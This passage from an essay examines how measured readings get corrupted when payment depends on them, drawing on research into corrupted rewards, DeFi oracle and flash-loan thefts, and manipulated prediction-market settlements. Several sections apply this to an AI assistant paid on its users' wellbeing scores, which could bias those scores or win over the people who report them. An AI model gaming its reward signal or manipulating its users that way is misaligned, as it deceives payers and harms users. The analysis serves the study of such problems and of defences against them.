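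They proved that both kinds of system can do almost as badly as possible, even when only a few situations give false readings. This can happen because the robot can learn the value of each situation only while it is in that situation. If it could ask someone in the kitchen about the shower, it could find the error. They also showed that a system can learn the true rewards if it can observe each situation from at least one place known to be reliable, or from more than twice as many places as could be corrupt. If two places might be corrupt, five are enough, because at least three will be right.

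An assistant that learns how its users are doing only from its own conversations with them is in much the same position as the robot. A relative, a doctor or an independent interviewer could each provide another view, but the extra sources don't help if the same influence affects all of them.

When no better data are available, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the system choose at random among many high-scoring options rather than always take the highest. If at most 0.1% of situations are corrupt and good ones are common, the system loses only about 6% of the possible reward. They connect this to a milder version of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stays useful as long as nobody optimises it too hard. But under a wellbeing contract, the operator would have to limit its own agent's optimisation and lose income as a result.

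### Is some falsification worth tolerating?

In the model, a payer can always stop falsification by lowering b to k. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, found something similar for contracts in which two people share risk and one can misreport the outcome at a cost. Under the best contract that prevents all misreporting, the payment is the same for all low outcomes, and above that range it changes by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of outcome. But they found that the best contract overall may allow some misreporting.

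In the model, whether the payer should tolerate some falsification depends on how much a real point is worth. Suppose k is still 8 and each real point is worth 70 to the payer. If b is 8, the agent produces 1.6 real points and no false ones, so the payer gets 112 of value for 12.8, a net gain of 99.2. If b is 10, the agent produces 2 real points and one false one, so the payer gets 140 of value for 30, a net gain of 110. Tolerating the false point is therefore better. If a real point is worth only 20, the net gains are 19.2 and 10, and preventing all falsification is better. The two contracts give the payer the same net gain when a real point is worth 43.

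Perez-Richet and Skreta go further and design tests that use falsification. Suppose a regulator wants to approve every car that meets an emissions limit. Approval is worth $100 to the manufacturer, and faking each unit of lower emissions costs $25. The regulator sets the pass mark four units stricter than the real limit. A car that beats the limit by one unit needs three fake units to pass, which cost $75, so the manufacturer fakes them. A car that misses the limit by one unit needs five, which cost $125, so the manufacturer doesn't fake them. Every car that meets the limit passes, and no other car does.

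This is clever but hard to recommend for healthcare, because a provider that helped its patients and refused to lie would fail the test. It also depends on falsification being expensive. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that when falsifying costs nothing, a test is informative only if it can detect falsification.

The same is true of tolerating false points. If f falls from 2 to 0.2 in the example where a real point is worth 70, a payer offering 10 per point gets ten false points instead of one, and its net gain drops from 110 to 20. These figures cover only money, and a patient whose record shows a false recovery may also lose treatment they still need.

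## What did flash-loan attacks show about trusting a reading taken at one moment?

Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists of lending, trading and similar services run by smart contracts. Since 2020, thieves have repeatedly taken money from DeFi services by changing a price for an instant. Blockchains record every transaction publicly, so researchers can work out almost exactly what an attacker spent and gained. These thefts are therefore some of the best evidence on what it costs to corrupt a data feed.

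A lender needs to know what a borrower's collateral is worth. When the lender is a smart contract, the easiest source is an exchange on the same blockchain, where the contract can read the spot price, which is the market price at a single moment.

Many of these exchanges hold a pool of two currencies and set the price by a formula. In the simplest version, the amounts of the two currencies, x and y, must always multiply to the same number:

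x × y = k

*Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pool with 10 ether (ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and 10 units of another token, so k, the product of the two amounts, is 100. If a trader puts in 10 ETH, the pool has 20 ETH and must keep 5 tokens for k to stay at 100, so the trader gets the other 5. This raises the price from 1 ETH per token to 20/5 = 4 ETH. In a pool 100 times larger, the same trade would raise the price by only 2%.

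The trader can then return the 5 tokens and get the 10 ETH back. Quadrupling the price for a moment therefore costs only the fees.

The security researcher samczsun (2020) explained in *So you want to use a price oracle* how a manipulated price can harm a lender. Suppose ETH trades at $400 and the lender requires $1.50 of collateral for every $1 it lends. A borrower who deposits 375 ETH, worth $150,000, can borrow $100,000. If a huge purchase has just pushed the exchange's price to $1,733, the same borrower can borrow $433,333, keep the loan, abandon the ETH and come out $283,333 ahead.

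A wrong price usually doesn't last, because other traders make money by correcting it. But one blockchain transaction can contain many steps, and nobody else can trade between them. Qin and colleagues compare this to locking every market involved until the last step is finished.

Flash loans let people who aren't rich use the method. By September 2020, the largest flash-loan pool offered more than $1 billion at a fee of 0.09%.

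### The bZx attack of 18 February 2020

bZx was a lending and trading service on Ethereum. Among other things, it lent ETH against sUSD, a token meant to be worth one US dollar. It took its price from Kyber, a network that sent each trade to whichever of its reserves offered the best rate. There were two reserves for sUSD, according to cosimo, in *bZx Second Hack*, and one of them was a pool on the exchange Uniswap. That pool held only about 880 ETH.

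Before the attack, 1 ETH bought 268.30 sUSD. The attacker then did the following in a single transaction, as Qin and colleagues reconstructed it:

| Step | Change in ETH | ETH held |
|---|---|---|
| Took a flash loan from bZx itself | +7,500 | 7,500 |
| Bought about 156,000 sUSD from the two reserves | −900 | 6,600 |
| Bought about 944,000 sUSD from Synthetix, the service that issues it | −3,518 | 3,082 |
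| Deposited all the sUSD with bZx and borrowed ETH against it | +6,799 | 9,881 |
| Repaid the flash loan | −7,500 | 2,381 |

The 900 ETH the attacker spent in the second step raised the price of sUSD. Afterwards, 1 ETH bought only about 106 sUSD on Uniswap and 108 from the other reserve, so sUSD looked about two and a half times as valuable as before. Synthetix was still selling sUSD at the normal rate, and the attacker bought most of the collateral there.

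At the normal rate, the attacker's 1.1 million sUSD was worth 4,099 ETH. bZx required collateral worth 150% of a loan, so it should have lent at most 2,733 ETH. It lent 6,799 ETH, so the attacker had no reason to repay the loan.

bZx's lenders lost about 2,700 ETH, while the attacker gained 2,381 ETH, or about $635,000. The difference of 319 ETH is what the attacker overpaid for sUSD while pushing up its price. Apart from a transaction fee of $119 and the risk of getting caught, that was the cost of corruption. The false price brought in more than eight times as much.

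This was possible because the attack's cost depended on the size of two small markets, while its profit depended on how much ETH bZx had available to lend. So every new deposit at bZx made an attack more profitable without making it harder. The attacker also risked little, because a failed attempt would have cost only the transaction fee.

### What did the contract check?

bZx knew about this danger. In September 2019, samczsun, in *Taking undercollateralized loans for fun and for profit*, had shown that borrowers could deceive bZx by moving prices on Kyber. bZx first restricted which tokens it accepted as collateral. When he found a way around that, it added a check on the spread, the gap between the price for buying a token and the price for selling it. If the gap was too wide, the contract refused the loan.

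This check works when an attacker distorts only one side of a market. samczsun noted that it depended on each token having at least one reserve that nobody could manipulate, and at the time every token bZx accepted had one. But in February 2020, sUSD had no such reserve. Both of its reserves set their prices by formula, with a small gap between buying and selling prices that depended mainly on their fees. The attacker moved both reserves to nearly the same wrong price, so the gap stayed small and the loan went through.

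bZx's contract tested whether two prices agreed with each other, but not whether either was close to what sUSD was worth. Other DeFi services were still pricing ETH at about 268 sUSD, and a comparison with any of them would have exposed the problem. DDEX, another exchange that samczsun had warned, responded by limiting its valuation of the dollar token DAI to between $0.95 and $1.05. A similar limit on sUSD would have ruled out the value of about $2.47 that bZx's contract in effect gave it.

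Having two reserves didn't help either, because the same person could move both for 900 ETH. Everitt and colleagues' remedy of comparing many sources depends on most of them staying reliable.

bZx's co-founder Kyle Kistner blamed the price feed, according to The Block's *bZx outlines changes in development framework after DeFi lending protocol exploits* (2020). He planned a new one that would eventually combine prices from three outside services.

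### The same mistake in 2026

Almost six years later, on 20 January 2026, an attacker used a flash loan to take 1,299 ETH, about $4.13 million, from a pool connected to Makina, a DeFi service that issues shares in the assets it manages. CertiK's *Makina Incident Analysis* explains that the attacker distorted the readings used to calculate Makina's share price and profited when the price rose. Protos' *Gmak! Flash loan hack hits DeFi platform Makina for $5M* reports that the security company BlockSec traced the flaw to how Makina valued its stake in a pool, which was by using that pool's spot price.

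bZx had taken the price of a borrower's collateral from an exchange, whereas Makina was calculating the value of its own holdings, which may look more like bookkeeping than a price feed. samczsun had described a very similar flaw in 2020, after reporting one in a savings service called yEarn, and warned that price oracles aren't always labelled as such.

Rekt's *MAKINA* (2026) reports that the attacker borrowed $280 million and that at least one of Makina's six audits had excluded losses from this kind of price manipulation. The number of audits was therefore a poor guide to this risk.

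BlockSec put Makina's total loss at $5.1 million, about $1 million more than CertiK's figure for what the attacker took. Some of the gap may be fees and bad prices the attacker paid, like the 319 ETH in the bZx case.

Makina recovered much of the money. An MEV builder, a business that assembles transactions into blocks and can profit from their order, had ended up with 1,023 ETH. By 22 January it had returned about 920 ETH and kept a 10% bounty, according to AMBCrypto's *Makina recovers majority of funds from exploit* (2026). Makina was lucky, because the recovery depended on the builder's willingness to cooperate.

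### A true reading of a distorted market

In the bZx attack of 18 February, every program ran as written. Quantstamp's *10 Quick and Dirty Facts about the bZx Hacks* says the flash loan "worked as intended". The reserves calculated their prices correctly, and bZx's contract read the price correctly and applied its lending rule to it.

Even the price was accurate in a narrow sense, since 1 ETH bought only about 108 sUSD from those reserves at that instant. samczsun points out that an exchange's price is accurate if people can trade at it, while a lender needs a price close to the collateral's fair market value because it may have to sell the collateral later. He compares reading a price mid-transaction to reading a scale before it has settled.

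In June 2019, one of the feeds behind Synthetix mistakenly reported the Korean won at 1,000 times its real value, and a trading bot made more than $1 billion on paper before its owner agreed to return the money for a reward. Comparing the feed with the currency market would have revealed this ordinary data error, but the same check would not have revealed the manipulation of bZx's price, which matched the markets it came from.

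Besides proving where a reading came from, someone has to establish that the moment it was taken was typical and that whoever gets paid didn't engineer it. The price bZx used would have passed the equivalent of all three checks that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists for outside AI tools. Similarly, a blood pressure cuff's log can show that the cuff took a reading at nine in the morning, but not that the patient's blood pressure is usually that low.

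### Have these attacks become rare?

The most systematic count of flash-loan attacks is a study in the *Journal of Financial Crime* by Tim Hall, a professor at the University of Winchester, and Remo Stieger, formerly of a risk intelligence company. Chowdhary (2026), in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits*, reports that they found 72 attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, which took $1.211 billion. That was 18.44% of the $6.568 billion that DeFi services lost to all successful attacks in the period.

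Hall and Stieger separate attacks that manipulate a price feed from those that exploit a flaw in a program's logic. bZx suffered one of each in February 2020. On 15 February, three days before the price-feed attack, someone made about $350,000 from a trade that left bZx with a loss. A better price feed would not have prevented this, because the flaw was in bZx's code. Its contracts contained a check that should have blocked the trade, but Qin and colleagues found that the code didn't invoke it properly.

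Logic flaws accounted for 28% of flash-loan losses up to January 2022 and 55% after that. This suggests that price feeds improved or attackers found better targets. But price manipulation still caused 45% of the losses in the later period. These percentages are also sensitive to a few very large thefts. Attacks of $10 million or more caused over 88% of the losses, and the largest took $197 million, about a sixth of the total.

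Hall and Stieger call the attacks significant "but not existential", partly because losses exceeded 0.5% of the money borrowed through flash loans in only one six-month period. That comparison is too reassuring because most flash lending has nothing to do with attacks. Flash loans totaled more than $2 trillion in 2024, according to a Bank of Canada paper, *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets*. Someone deciding whether to put money into a contract needs to know what share of the money in such contracts gets stolen.

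Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* gives a more dramatic figure, that flash-loan attacks fell from 54% of DeFi losses in 2020 to under 1% in 2025. News reports such as The Block's *Immunefi says DeFi is 'getting safer' as exploit losses fall 74%* (2026) repeated it. Immunefi runs a platform that pays people for finding security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in showing that security work is effective. Its analysis used 460 incidents from the data site DefiLlama and left out fraud and thefts from centralised exchanges.

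The 54% starting figure is less reliable than the later ones because it comes from the year with the poorest coverage. Immunefi says its data are most complete from 2021 onwards. The later decline is easier to believe. Flash-loan price manipulation and a related group of attacks made up nearly 19% of losses in 2022 and under 1% in 2025. Total losses also fell, from $2.62 billion to $680 million, so losses from these attacks fell from almost $500 million to less than $7 million.

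How much flash-loan attacks have declined depends on what counts as one. In May 2025 the exchange Cetus lost $223 million in a theft. Zealynx's *Flash loan attacks*, a guide from a security company, includes the theft because borrowed funds made it profitable, although the flaw was an arithmetic error. Immunefi attributes 89% of 2025 losses to flaws in program logic, and presumably put Cetus in that category. Counting it as a flash-loan attack instead would raise the flash-loan share of 2025 losses from under 1% to about a third.

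Both ways of counting are reasonable. Hall and Stieger's method, which includes any attack that used a flash loan, shows how much damage the loans make possible. Immunefi's method is more relevant to a data feed, because a theft like the one from Cetus doesn't depend on a distorted reading.

The incidents of 2026 are consistent with Immunefi's description of small but continuing losses. Makina's $4.13 million loss was about 0.4% of the roughly $972 million that the crypto industry lost to exploits in the first half of the year, a total from The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026*. In October an attacker used a flash loan to redeem overvalued shares in an investment vault on the Avalanche blockchain, according to EconoTimes' *Avalanche Tranche Vault Loses About $1.01 Million in USD Coin (USDC)* (2026).

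But fewer flash-loan attacks does not necessarily mean less price manipulation. Nethermind's *Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) counts 37 price manipulation incidents in 2024, with or without flash loans, and estimates losses of about $52 million, roughly a tenth of Immunefi's total for the year. In 2026, the lending service Moonwell lost $8.7 million, about twice what the attacker took from Makina, after someone drove up the price of a thinly traded token and borrowed against it. *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year* (White, 2026) describes the theft without mentioning a flash loan.

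## How have price feeds been corrupted without flash loans?

Before a contract pays out on a price, people trade an asset, a data service turns the trades into a quote, an oracle combines quotes into one figure, and someone submits that figure to the contract, which may check it. Attackers have found ways to corrupt each of these steps, and feeds also fail by accident.

| Case | What went wrong | Amount involved |
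|---|---|---|
| Mango Markets, October 2022 | A trader moved the market price | $110 million taken |
| Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin bets, 2026 | Traders moved the market price | About $8.2 million won in two months |
| Nostra, September 2026 | The oracle mixed a bad quote with a good one | $3.5 million borrowed |
| BonqDAO, February 2023 | The person reporting the price had little to lose | $120 million, as first reported |
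| Ostium, July 2026 | The contract acted on forged or wrongly accepted reports | $23.75 million lost |
| Bonzo Lend, July 2026 | A checking program accepted an invalid report | $9.05 million borrowed |
| Vesu, September 2026 | The feed was wrong, with no attacker reported | About $3 million of collateral affected |

### Moving the market itself

Mango Markets was a trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain. In October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg used several million dollars to place a large bet there that Mango's token, MNGO, would go up. He then bought MNGO on the outside exchanges that Mango used to price the token, and the price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. Under Mango's contracts, he could use his paper profit as collateral, and he borrowed about $110 million of other people's deposits. He later returned about $67 million under a deal with Mango's token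 holders.

As at bZx, the contracts read a real market price and applied their rules to it correctly. But Eisenberg couldn't do everything in a single transaction, so he had to risk his own money and keep the price high while other traders could sell to him. He succeeded because few people traded MNGO. A low limit on borrowing against MNGO would have kept the loss small, however high the price went.

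Such a limit has to cover every way of adding collateral. Venus, another lending service, accepted at most 14.5 million units of a thinly traded token called THE. In March 2026 an attacker got around the limit and built up 53.2 million, then borrowed about $14.9 million against them. According to Venus Protocol's *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem* (2026), the attack left the service with just over $2 million in bad debt.

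Eisenberg argued that he had only used Mango as its designers built it, but a New York jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions because the case had too little connection to New York, which left prosecutors free to retry those charges. He also acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Eisenberg had made false representations to Mango.

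Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal, arguing that the judge "ignored critical evidence", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. No decision on the appeal appears to be public, so the May 2025 ruling still stands.

The ruling doesn't make this kind of trading legal. *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the court judged the trading on other exchanges by its effect on the broader market, regardless of Mango's own rules. Still, the acquittal suggests that if a contract pays automatically on a number and never requires the provider to state that the number is honest, it may be hard to prove later that the provider lied. A wellbeing contract could require the provider to make that statement with every set of scores.

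### Can traders move the price of Bitcoin?

The prices of MNGO and THE were easy to move because their markets were small, but Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that using only prices from large markets isn't enough to prevent manipulation. They studied a bet on Polymarket, a prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain. The bet pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute round is at least as high as at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new round starts every five minutes, day and night.

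Polymarket took the price from Chainlink, an oracle service that combines trades from many exchanges and twice takes the median of several calculations. This protects against one broken or dishonest source, but not against a change in the market. Traders who profit from price gaps keep the price on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, within a few hundredths of a percent of Chainlink's, so someone who pushed the price on Binance could push Chainlink's too.

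In half of all five-minute rounds, Bitcoin's price changed by less than 0.07%, so a small push in the last few seconds could decide who won. A manipulator didn't have to outweigh the whole round's Bitcoin trading, so even a bet this small could be worth manipulating. In a typical round, people traded about 105,000 of the $1 contracts, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance.

The bet opened on 12 February 2026, so Dai and colleagues could compare trading on Binance before and after that date. They divided each round into ten-second slices and measured the imbalance between buying and selling in each. Before the launch, the imbalance in the last slice was similar to that in the earlier ones. Afterwards, it was about 50% larger relative to the rest of the round.

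The increase was largest in the rounds where a push could matter most. In the roughly 6% of rounds that were still close to even ten seconds before the end, it was about 3.9 times as large as in other rounds. In the ten seconds after the end, the price reversed about a quarter of its final movement. If the traders had been acting on real news about Bitcoin, the change should have lasted.

To find the rounds most likely to contain a push, the researchers divided the final imbalance by the typical imbalance earlier in the same round. They took the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 rounds, in which the final imbalance was at least 16 times the typical one. These rounds fell disproportionately overnight and on weekends, when it takes less money to move the price. The underdog in them, meaning the side that the market considered less likely to win, did much better when the push was in its favour:

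| Favourite's chance ten seconds before the end | Underdog's win rate in normal rounds | Underdog's win rate with a push behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% |

These figures show that late trading decided many of the bets, but they don't show why people were trading, because a burst of buying raises the price whatever the motive. Better evidence of intent is that the extra trading began when the bet was introduced, was strongest in close rounds, and moved the price only briefly.

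The Bitcoin buying doesn't look like dealers protecting themselves against losses on bets they had sold, an innocent explanation that Dai and colleagues also considered. When a bet is nearly decided, a dealer has almost nothing to protect against. In closer rounds, a dealer would normally buy gradually as the risk built up, but this buying came all at once at the end.

### How much did the manipulators make?

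The researchers labelled an account a manipulator if it took part in at least five pushed rounds and made at least $2,000 on them in total. Of about 243,000 accounts, 821 met this test. Together they won $8.2 million in pushed rounds over two months. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in those rounds, and market makers, who offer prices to both buyers and sellers, lost $0.6 million.

The $8.2 million is probably more than manipulation earned. The test selects accounts because they won, so it may include some that were just lucky, as the researchers acknowledge. They point out that the same accounts only broke even in normal rounds, but luck would produce that pattern too. The total also doesn't subtract Polymarket's fees or any losses on the Bitcoin that manipulators bought and resold.

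Those losses were probably small. Earlier in the pushed rounds, the typical ten-second imbalance was $18,000, and 16 times that is $288,000. Buying that much Bitcoin and reselling it at a loss of 0.1% would cost $288. The 821 accounts together won an average of $5,096 per pushed round. So even in one of the world's most active markets, corrupting the price could earn many times what it costs.

Ordinary bettors can lose even when everyone knows that manipulators push the price. In Dai and colleagues' model, Bitcoin dealers know that a late buyer may only be trying to win a bet, so they raise their prices less after a late purchase. The final price therefore tends to be a little too low for people who bet on a rise. Manipulators can make up for this by pushing the price up, but ordinary bettors, who paid the same for the bet, can't. An honest clinic would have a similar problem if a payer discounted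 every clinic's scores because some exaggerated.

### What stopped the pushes?

Polymarket also ran a heavily traded fifteen-minute Bitcoin bet that settled by the same rule. But it increased the imbalance in the last ten seconds by only about 7%, and the price didn't reverse afterwards. Over a longer period, Bitcoin's price usually moves too far from where it started for a small push to change the result.

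In August 2026 Polymarket began using a 30-second average price for the five-minute bet, and a week later, on 14 August, it switched to a 60-second time-weighted average. A push in the last ten seconds now changes the final price by a sixth as much as it did before the two changes.

Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with the 79 days that began on 14 August. Before the change, underdogs with a chance of 10% or less won 27% of the time when a push favored them and 0.7% of the time in normal rounds. Afterwards, they won 2.5% of the time with a push and 2.0% without one. The 921 accounts that met the manipulator test before the change had made $7.4 million in pushed rounds, and they made $8,000 over the later period.

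Some of that fall in profits is to be expected, because the researchers chose the accounts for their past winnings. The extra late trading in close rounds also disappeared, which is more convincing evidence that people stopped trying to manipulate the price. The researchers found little sign that manipulators had switched to pushing the price throughout the minute.

This is good evidence that averaging works against a brief distortion. Averaging would protect much less against an AI assistant that influences its users' answers every day, because the influence would affect every reading.

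Similar bets are spreading to other markets. In August 2026 Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, introduced fifteen-minute bets on gold and silver. Dai and colleagues are less worried about the options on the Nasdaq-100 share index that US regulators approved in April. These run for at least a week and settle at the price set in the exchange's closing auction, which combines many people's orders and is hard for one trader to move.

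### Averaging a false price with a true one

Nostra, a lending service on the Starknet blockchain, announced on 17 September 2026 that someone had borrowed about $3.5 million using Nostra's own token, NSTR, as collateral valued at a false price. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) reports that all the NSTR in circulation was worth about $550,000 that morning. One researcher calculated that the collateral was really worth about $421.

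The attacker created a new NSTR pool with little money in it and left the token's main market alone. GeckoTerminal, which tracks prices across many pools, then appears to have started using the new pool as its source for NSTR. A small purchase there pushed the quoted price from less than a cent to just over $99.

Nostra's oracle, Pragma, also had an accurate quote from another service, but it blended the two quotes. The resulting price was about 8,306 times the real one, according to the same researcher. A plain average would give roughly that result. If NSTR was worth $0.006, averaging that with $99 gives about $49.50, which is about 8,250 times the true price.

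Adding a good source to a bad one therefore barely helped. If there had been three quotes, two of them sound, the middle value would have been close to the true price, in line with the rule from Everitt and colleagues. With only two quotes, it may be impossible to tell which is wrong, but the contract can refuse to lend when they differ by a factor of thousands. Even this crude check would have worked at Nostra, whereas comparing two prices failed at bZx because both were wrong in the same way.

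Nostra had reason to expect trouble because its oracle had overstated the value of two other tokens about threefold in March 2025. Nostra stopped lending against those tokens and admitted that it had no fallback price source. Pragma says it had also warned Nostra that the NSTR feed was high-risk. Even with the false price, a borrowing limit would have helped, since the loan was more than six times the value of all NSTR in circulation.

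### When reporters have little to lose

BonqDAO was a lending service that took prices from Tellor, an oracle that lets anyone report a figure after putting down a deposit. For a limited time, anyone else can pay a fee to dispute the report, and holders of Tellor's token then vote on it. If the reporter loses, whoever disputed the report gets the deposit.

In February 2023 an attacker deposited 10 Tellor tokens, worth less than $200, to become a reporter, then submitted a false, very high price for ALBT, the token of a company called AllianceBlock. BonqDAO's contracts used the new price immediately and let the attacker borrow against ALBT at that value. Haqshanas's *$120 Million Exploit* reports losses of $120 million.

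The attacker earned much less than $120 million, because that total was based on token prices that collapsed once the selling began. But even 1% of it, $1.2 million, would have been more than 6,000 times the deposit, so losing the deposit mattered little.

A deposit large enough to deter this theft would probably have needed to be in the millions, and few people would tie up that much money to report the price of a minor token. Waiting before using a new price is cheaper. Clawditor's *BonqDAO* (2023) suggests using the previous report, or holding off until the time for disputes has passed. Other people could then have challenged the ALBT price before any money moved. Clawditor also suggests limiting how far a price can change within an hour, and pausing when two oracles differ by more than, for example, 5%.

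A delay can hurt a lender, because an old price may be badly wrong when the market is falling. A wellbeing contract that pays once a month or once a year could wait much more easily. But a dispute period only helps if somebody else can recognise a false report. Anyone could look up what ALBT was worth, but there is no market price to check a user's loneliness against. Even disputes about public events can be hard to settle by a vote.

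### When the contract accepts an invalid report

Bonzo Lend, a lending service on the Hedera network, took some of its prices from an oracle company called Supra. A program called a verifier was supposed to check that each price update was genuine before Bonzo's contracts could use it.

Early on 11 July 2026, someone deposited 250 units of a token called SAUCE, worth less than $4 in total. Twelve minutes later, the same person submitted a price update. According to Rekt's *Bonzo Finance*, the verifier accepted the malformed update because it didn't properly check its inputs. The price of SAUCE in Bonzo's system rose about a trillionfold.

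The attacker then borrowed about $9.05 million. A second person borrowed about $1 million but promised to return it, according to The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million*, which draws on Bonzo's preliminary incident report. Supra has since fixed the verifier. Web3 Is Going Great's *Bonzo Lend exploited for $9 million in oracle attack* reports that Bonzo has said it will reimburse users with support from the Hedera Foundation.

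An average of market prices wouldn't have prevented this, because the attacker never had to move the market. A second oracle probably would have. The security company QuillAudits points out that Bonzo had two oracles for HBAR, Hedera's main currency, and for the dollar token USDC, but only one for SAUCE. A limit on price changes would also have worked, because the reported price of SAUCE jumped a trillionfold, from its normal 1.5 cents or so to about $15 billion.

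In the same month Ostium, a service for trading derivatives, lost $23.75 million, also because of forged or wrongly accepted price reports.

Signing data makes forgery harder, but the program that checks the signatures can have bugs. If a wellbeing contract relied on signed readings from blood pressure cuffs, a bug in that program could let someone submit readings that no cuff took. The payer would still need to check whether the values were plausible.

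### When nobody attacked the feed

On 4 September 2026, less than two weeks before the Nostra theft, Pragma briefly sent wrong prices to Vesu, another lending service on Starknet. Such services automatically sell (liquidate) a borrower's collateral when its value falls too close to the size of the loan. The wrong prices triggered the liquidation of 47 positions and affected about $3 million of collateral, according to Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026).

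Vesu said that its contracts had worked as intended and that it was working with Pragma and others to recover the money. A second price source or a pause after a sudden price change might have protected the borrowers, who had done nothing wrong. But a pause would also expose lenders to losses when prices really were collapsing.

In a wellbeing contract, a faulty feed could just as easily deprive an honest provider of its payment. Accidents also make the heavy fines in the earlier model harder to justify. If some false readings are accidental, providers that never cheat will pay them too, and the careful ones may refuse to sign.

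The payer therefore needs to find out why a reading was wrong before it punishes anyone. On a public blockchain this can be quick. Researchers worked out most of the Nostra theft within about a day of the announcement, because they could trace the transactions. A sudden rise in life satisfaction scores would be much harder to explain, because the conversations that might have caused it are private.

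## What happens when payment depends on a reported event?

Prediction markets are a closer match for wellbeing contracts than DeFi price feeds are, because they pay on events such as whether a missile landed or a president wore a suit. Somebody has to observe the event and report it, and people may then disagree about what the report means. In DeFi, anyone who doubted a price could usually check another market that traded the same thing, but no market price can establish whether these events happened.

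Polymarket, where traders pushed Bitcoin's price to win five-minute bets, also takes bets on weather, war and politics. Most of these bets settle without trouble. The ones that went wrong show how people behave when payment depends on a thermometer reading, a reporter's account or a panel's vote.

### A temperature sensor near Paris

Polymarket used to settle bets on Paris's daily high temperature with readings from one sensor that the French weather service, Météo-France, ran at Charles de Gaulle airport. On 15 April 2026, the reading suddenly jumped. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), a trader who had bet $119 on an unusually warm day made a profit of $21,398.

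Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) reports that a temperature sensor's readings spiked twice in a month, and that bets on the two spikes won around $34,000 in total. It also reports that Polymarket's odds had put the chance of such a temperature below 1%. The sensor stood by a public road, where it was easy to reach.

The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area recorded the spike of 15 April, and that the winning bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. After meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, the trader deleted the account. Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police, citing its data analysis and "physical findings on one of our instruments". Those findings are the best evidence of tampering because they don't depend on anyone's betting record. The hairdryer mentioned in headlines is only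 a guess by weather watchers and Polymarket users.

Police were still investigating when NPR reported on the case, and no arrest or finding appears to have been made public since. So nobody has shown who interfered with the sensor or whether the trader was involved. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport, Paris–Le Bourget, but there is no sign that it took back any winnings.

The switch left the bets dependent on a single instrument. Comparing its readings with those from nearby stations would have been a better defence, since temperatures a few miles apart rarely differ much for long. This kind of comparison would be harder to use with wellbeing scores, because one user's life satisfaction can jump for a real reason, such as falling in love, while everyone else's stays the same.

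Gamblers have long interfered with weather readings. Jamie Pietruska, a historian at Rutgers University, describes earlier cases in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*. In 1871 the New York Times reported that people betting on rain sometimes blocked the pipes. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other American cities offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperatures. Others altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to the newspapers, so the Weather Bureau asked editors to refuse any report with erasures.

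### Threats to a reporter

On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside the town of Beit Shemesh and injured nobody. Polymarket users had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Calcalist's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* later put the total at $23 million. Under the rules of the bet, a missile that Israel intercepted didn't count, even if it caused damage on the ground. People who had bet "No" therefore needed the explosion to have come from debris from an interception.

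*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes how gamblers tried to get Fabian to change a report. They first sent polite emails claiming that only fragments had fallen and asking for a correction. Then a forged screenshot circulated in which Fabian appeared to agree to make one. A journalist at another outlet also passed on a request from an acquaintance. The acquaintance turned out to have placed bets and offered the journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian.

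On 15 March a man calling himself Haim began to threaten Fabian on WhatsApp. He wrote that Fabian was about to make "us" lose $900,000, gave details about Fabian's family and neighbourhood, and offered him money to give in. The Washington Post reviewed one of the messages, according to its report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

NDTV says Fabian briefly considered revising the report but left it unchanged. He went to the police and published his account. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved and would give their details to the authorities. It did not answer The Times of Israel's question about whether it could prevent such threats.

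Fabian had never agreed to serve as an oracle for the bet. He had no deposit at risk, nobody paid him extra for accuracy, and changing a few words would have taken him a minute. The only protection against a false report was his refusal to lie, even under threat. The forged screenshot was a separate danger because it could have misled the people settling the bet even if his report stayed the same.

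In a wellbeing contract, users, relatives and interviewers would be in Fabian's position. The provider would already know many of them and talk to some every day. It wouldn't need to threaten them, because it could offer a discount or a favour that looks like good service.

### An edit to a war map

Four months before the threats to Fabian, someone did change a record that decided a bet. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the war in Ukraine. Polymarket used it to settle a bet on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by 15 November 2025. The answer would be "Yes" if any part of an intersection in the town was shaded red on the map by the deadline, even if Russia lost the intersection afterwards.

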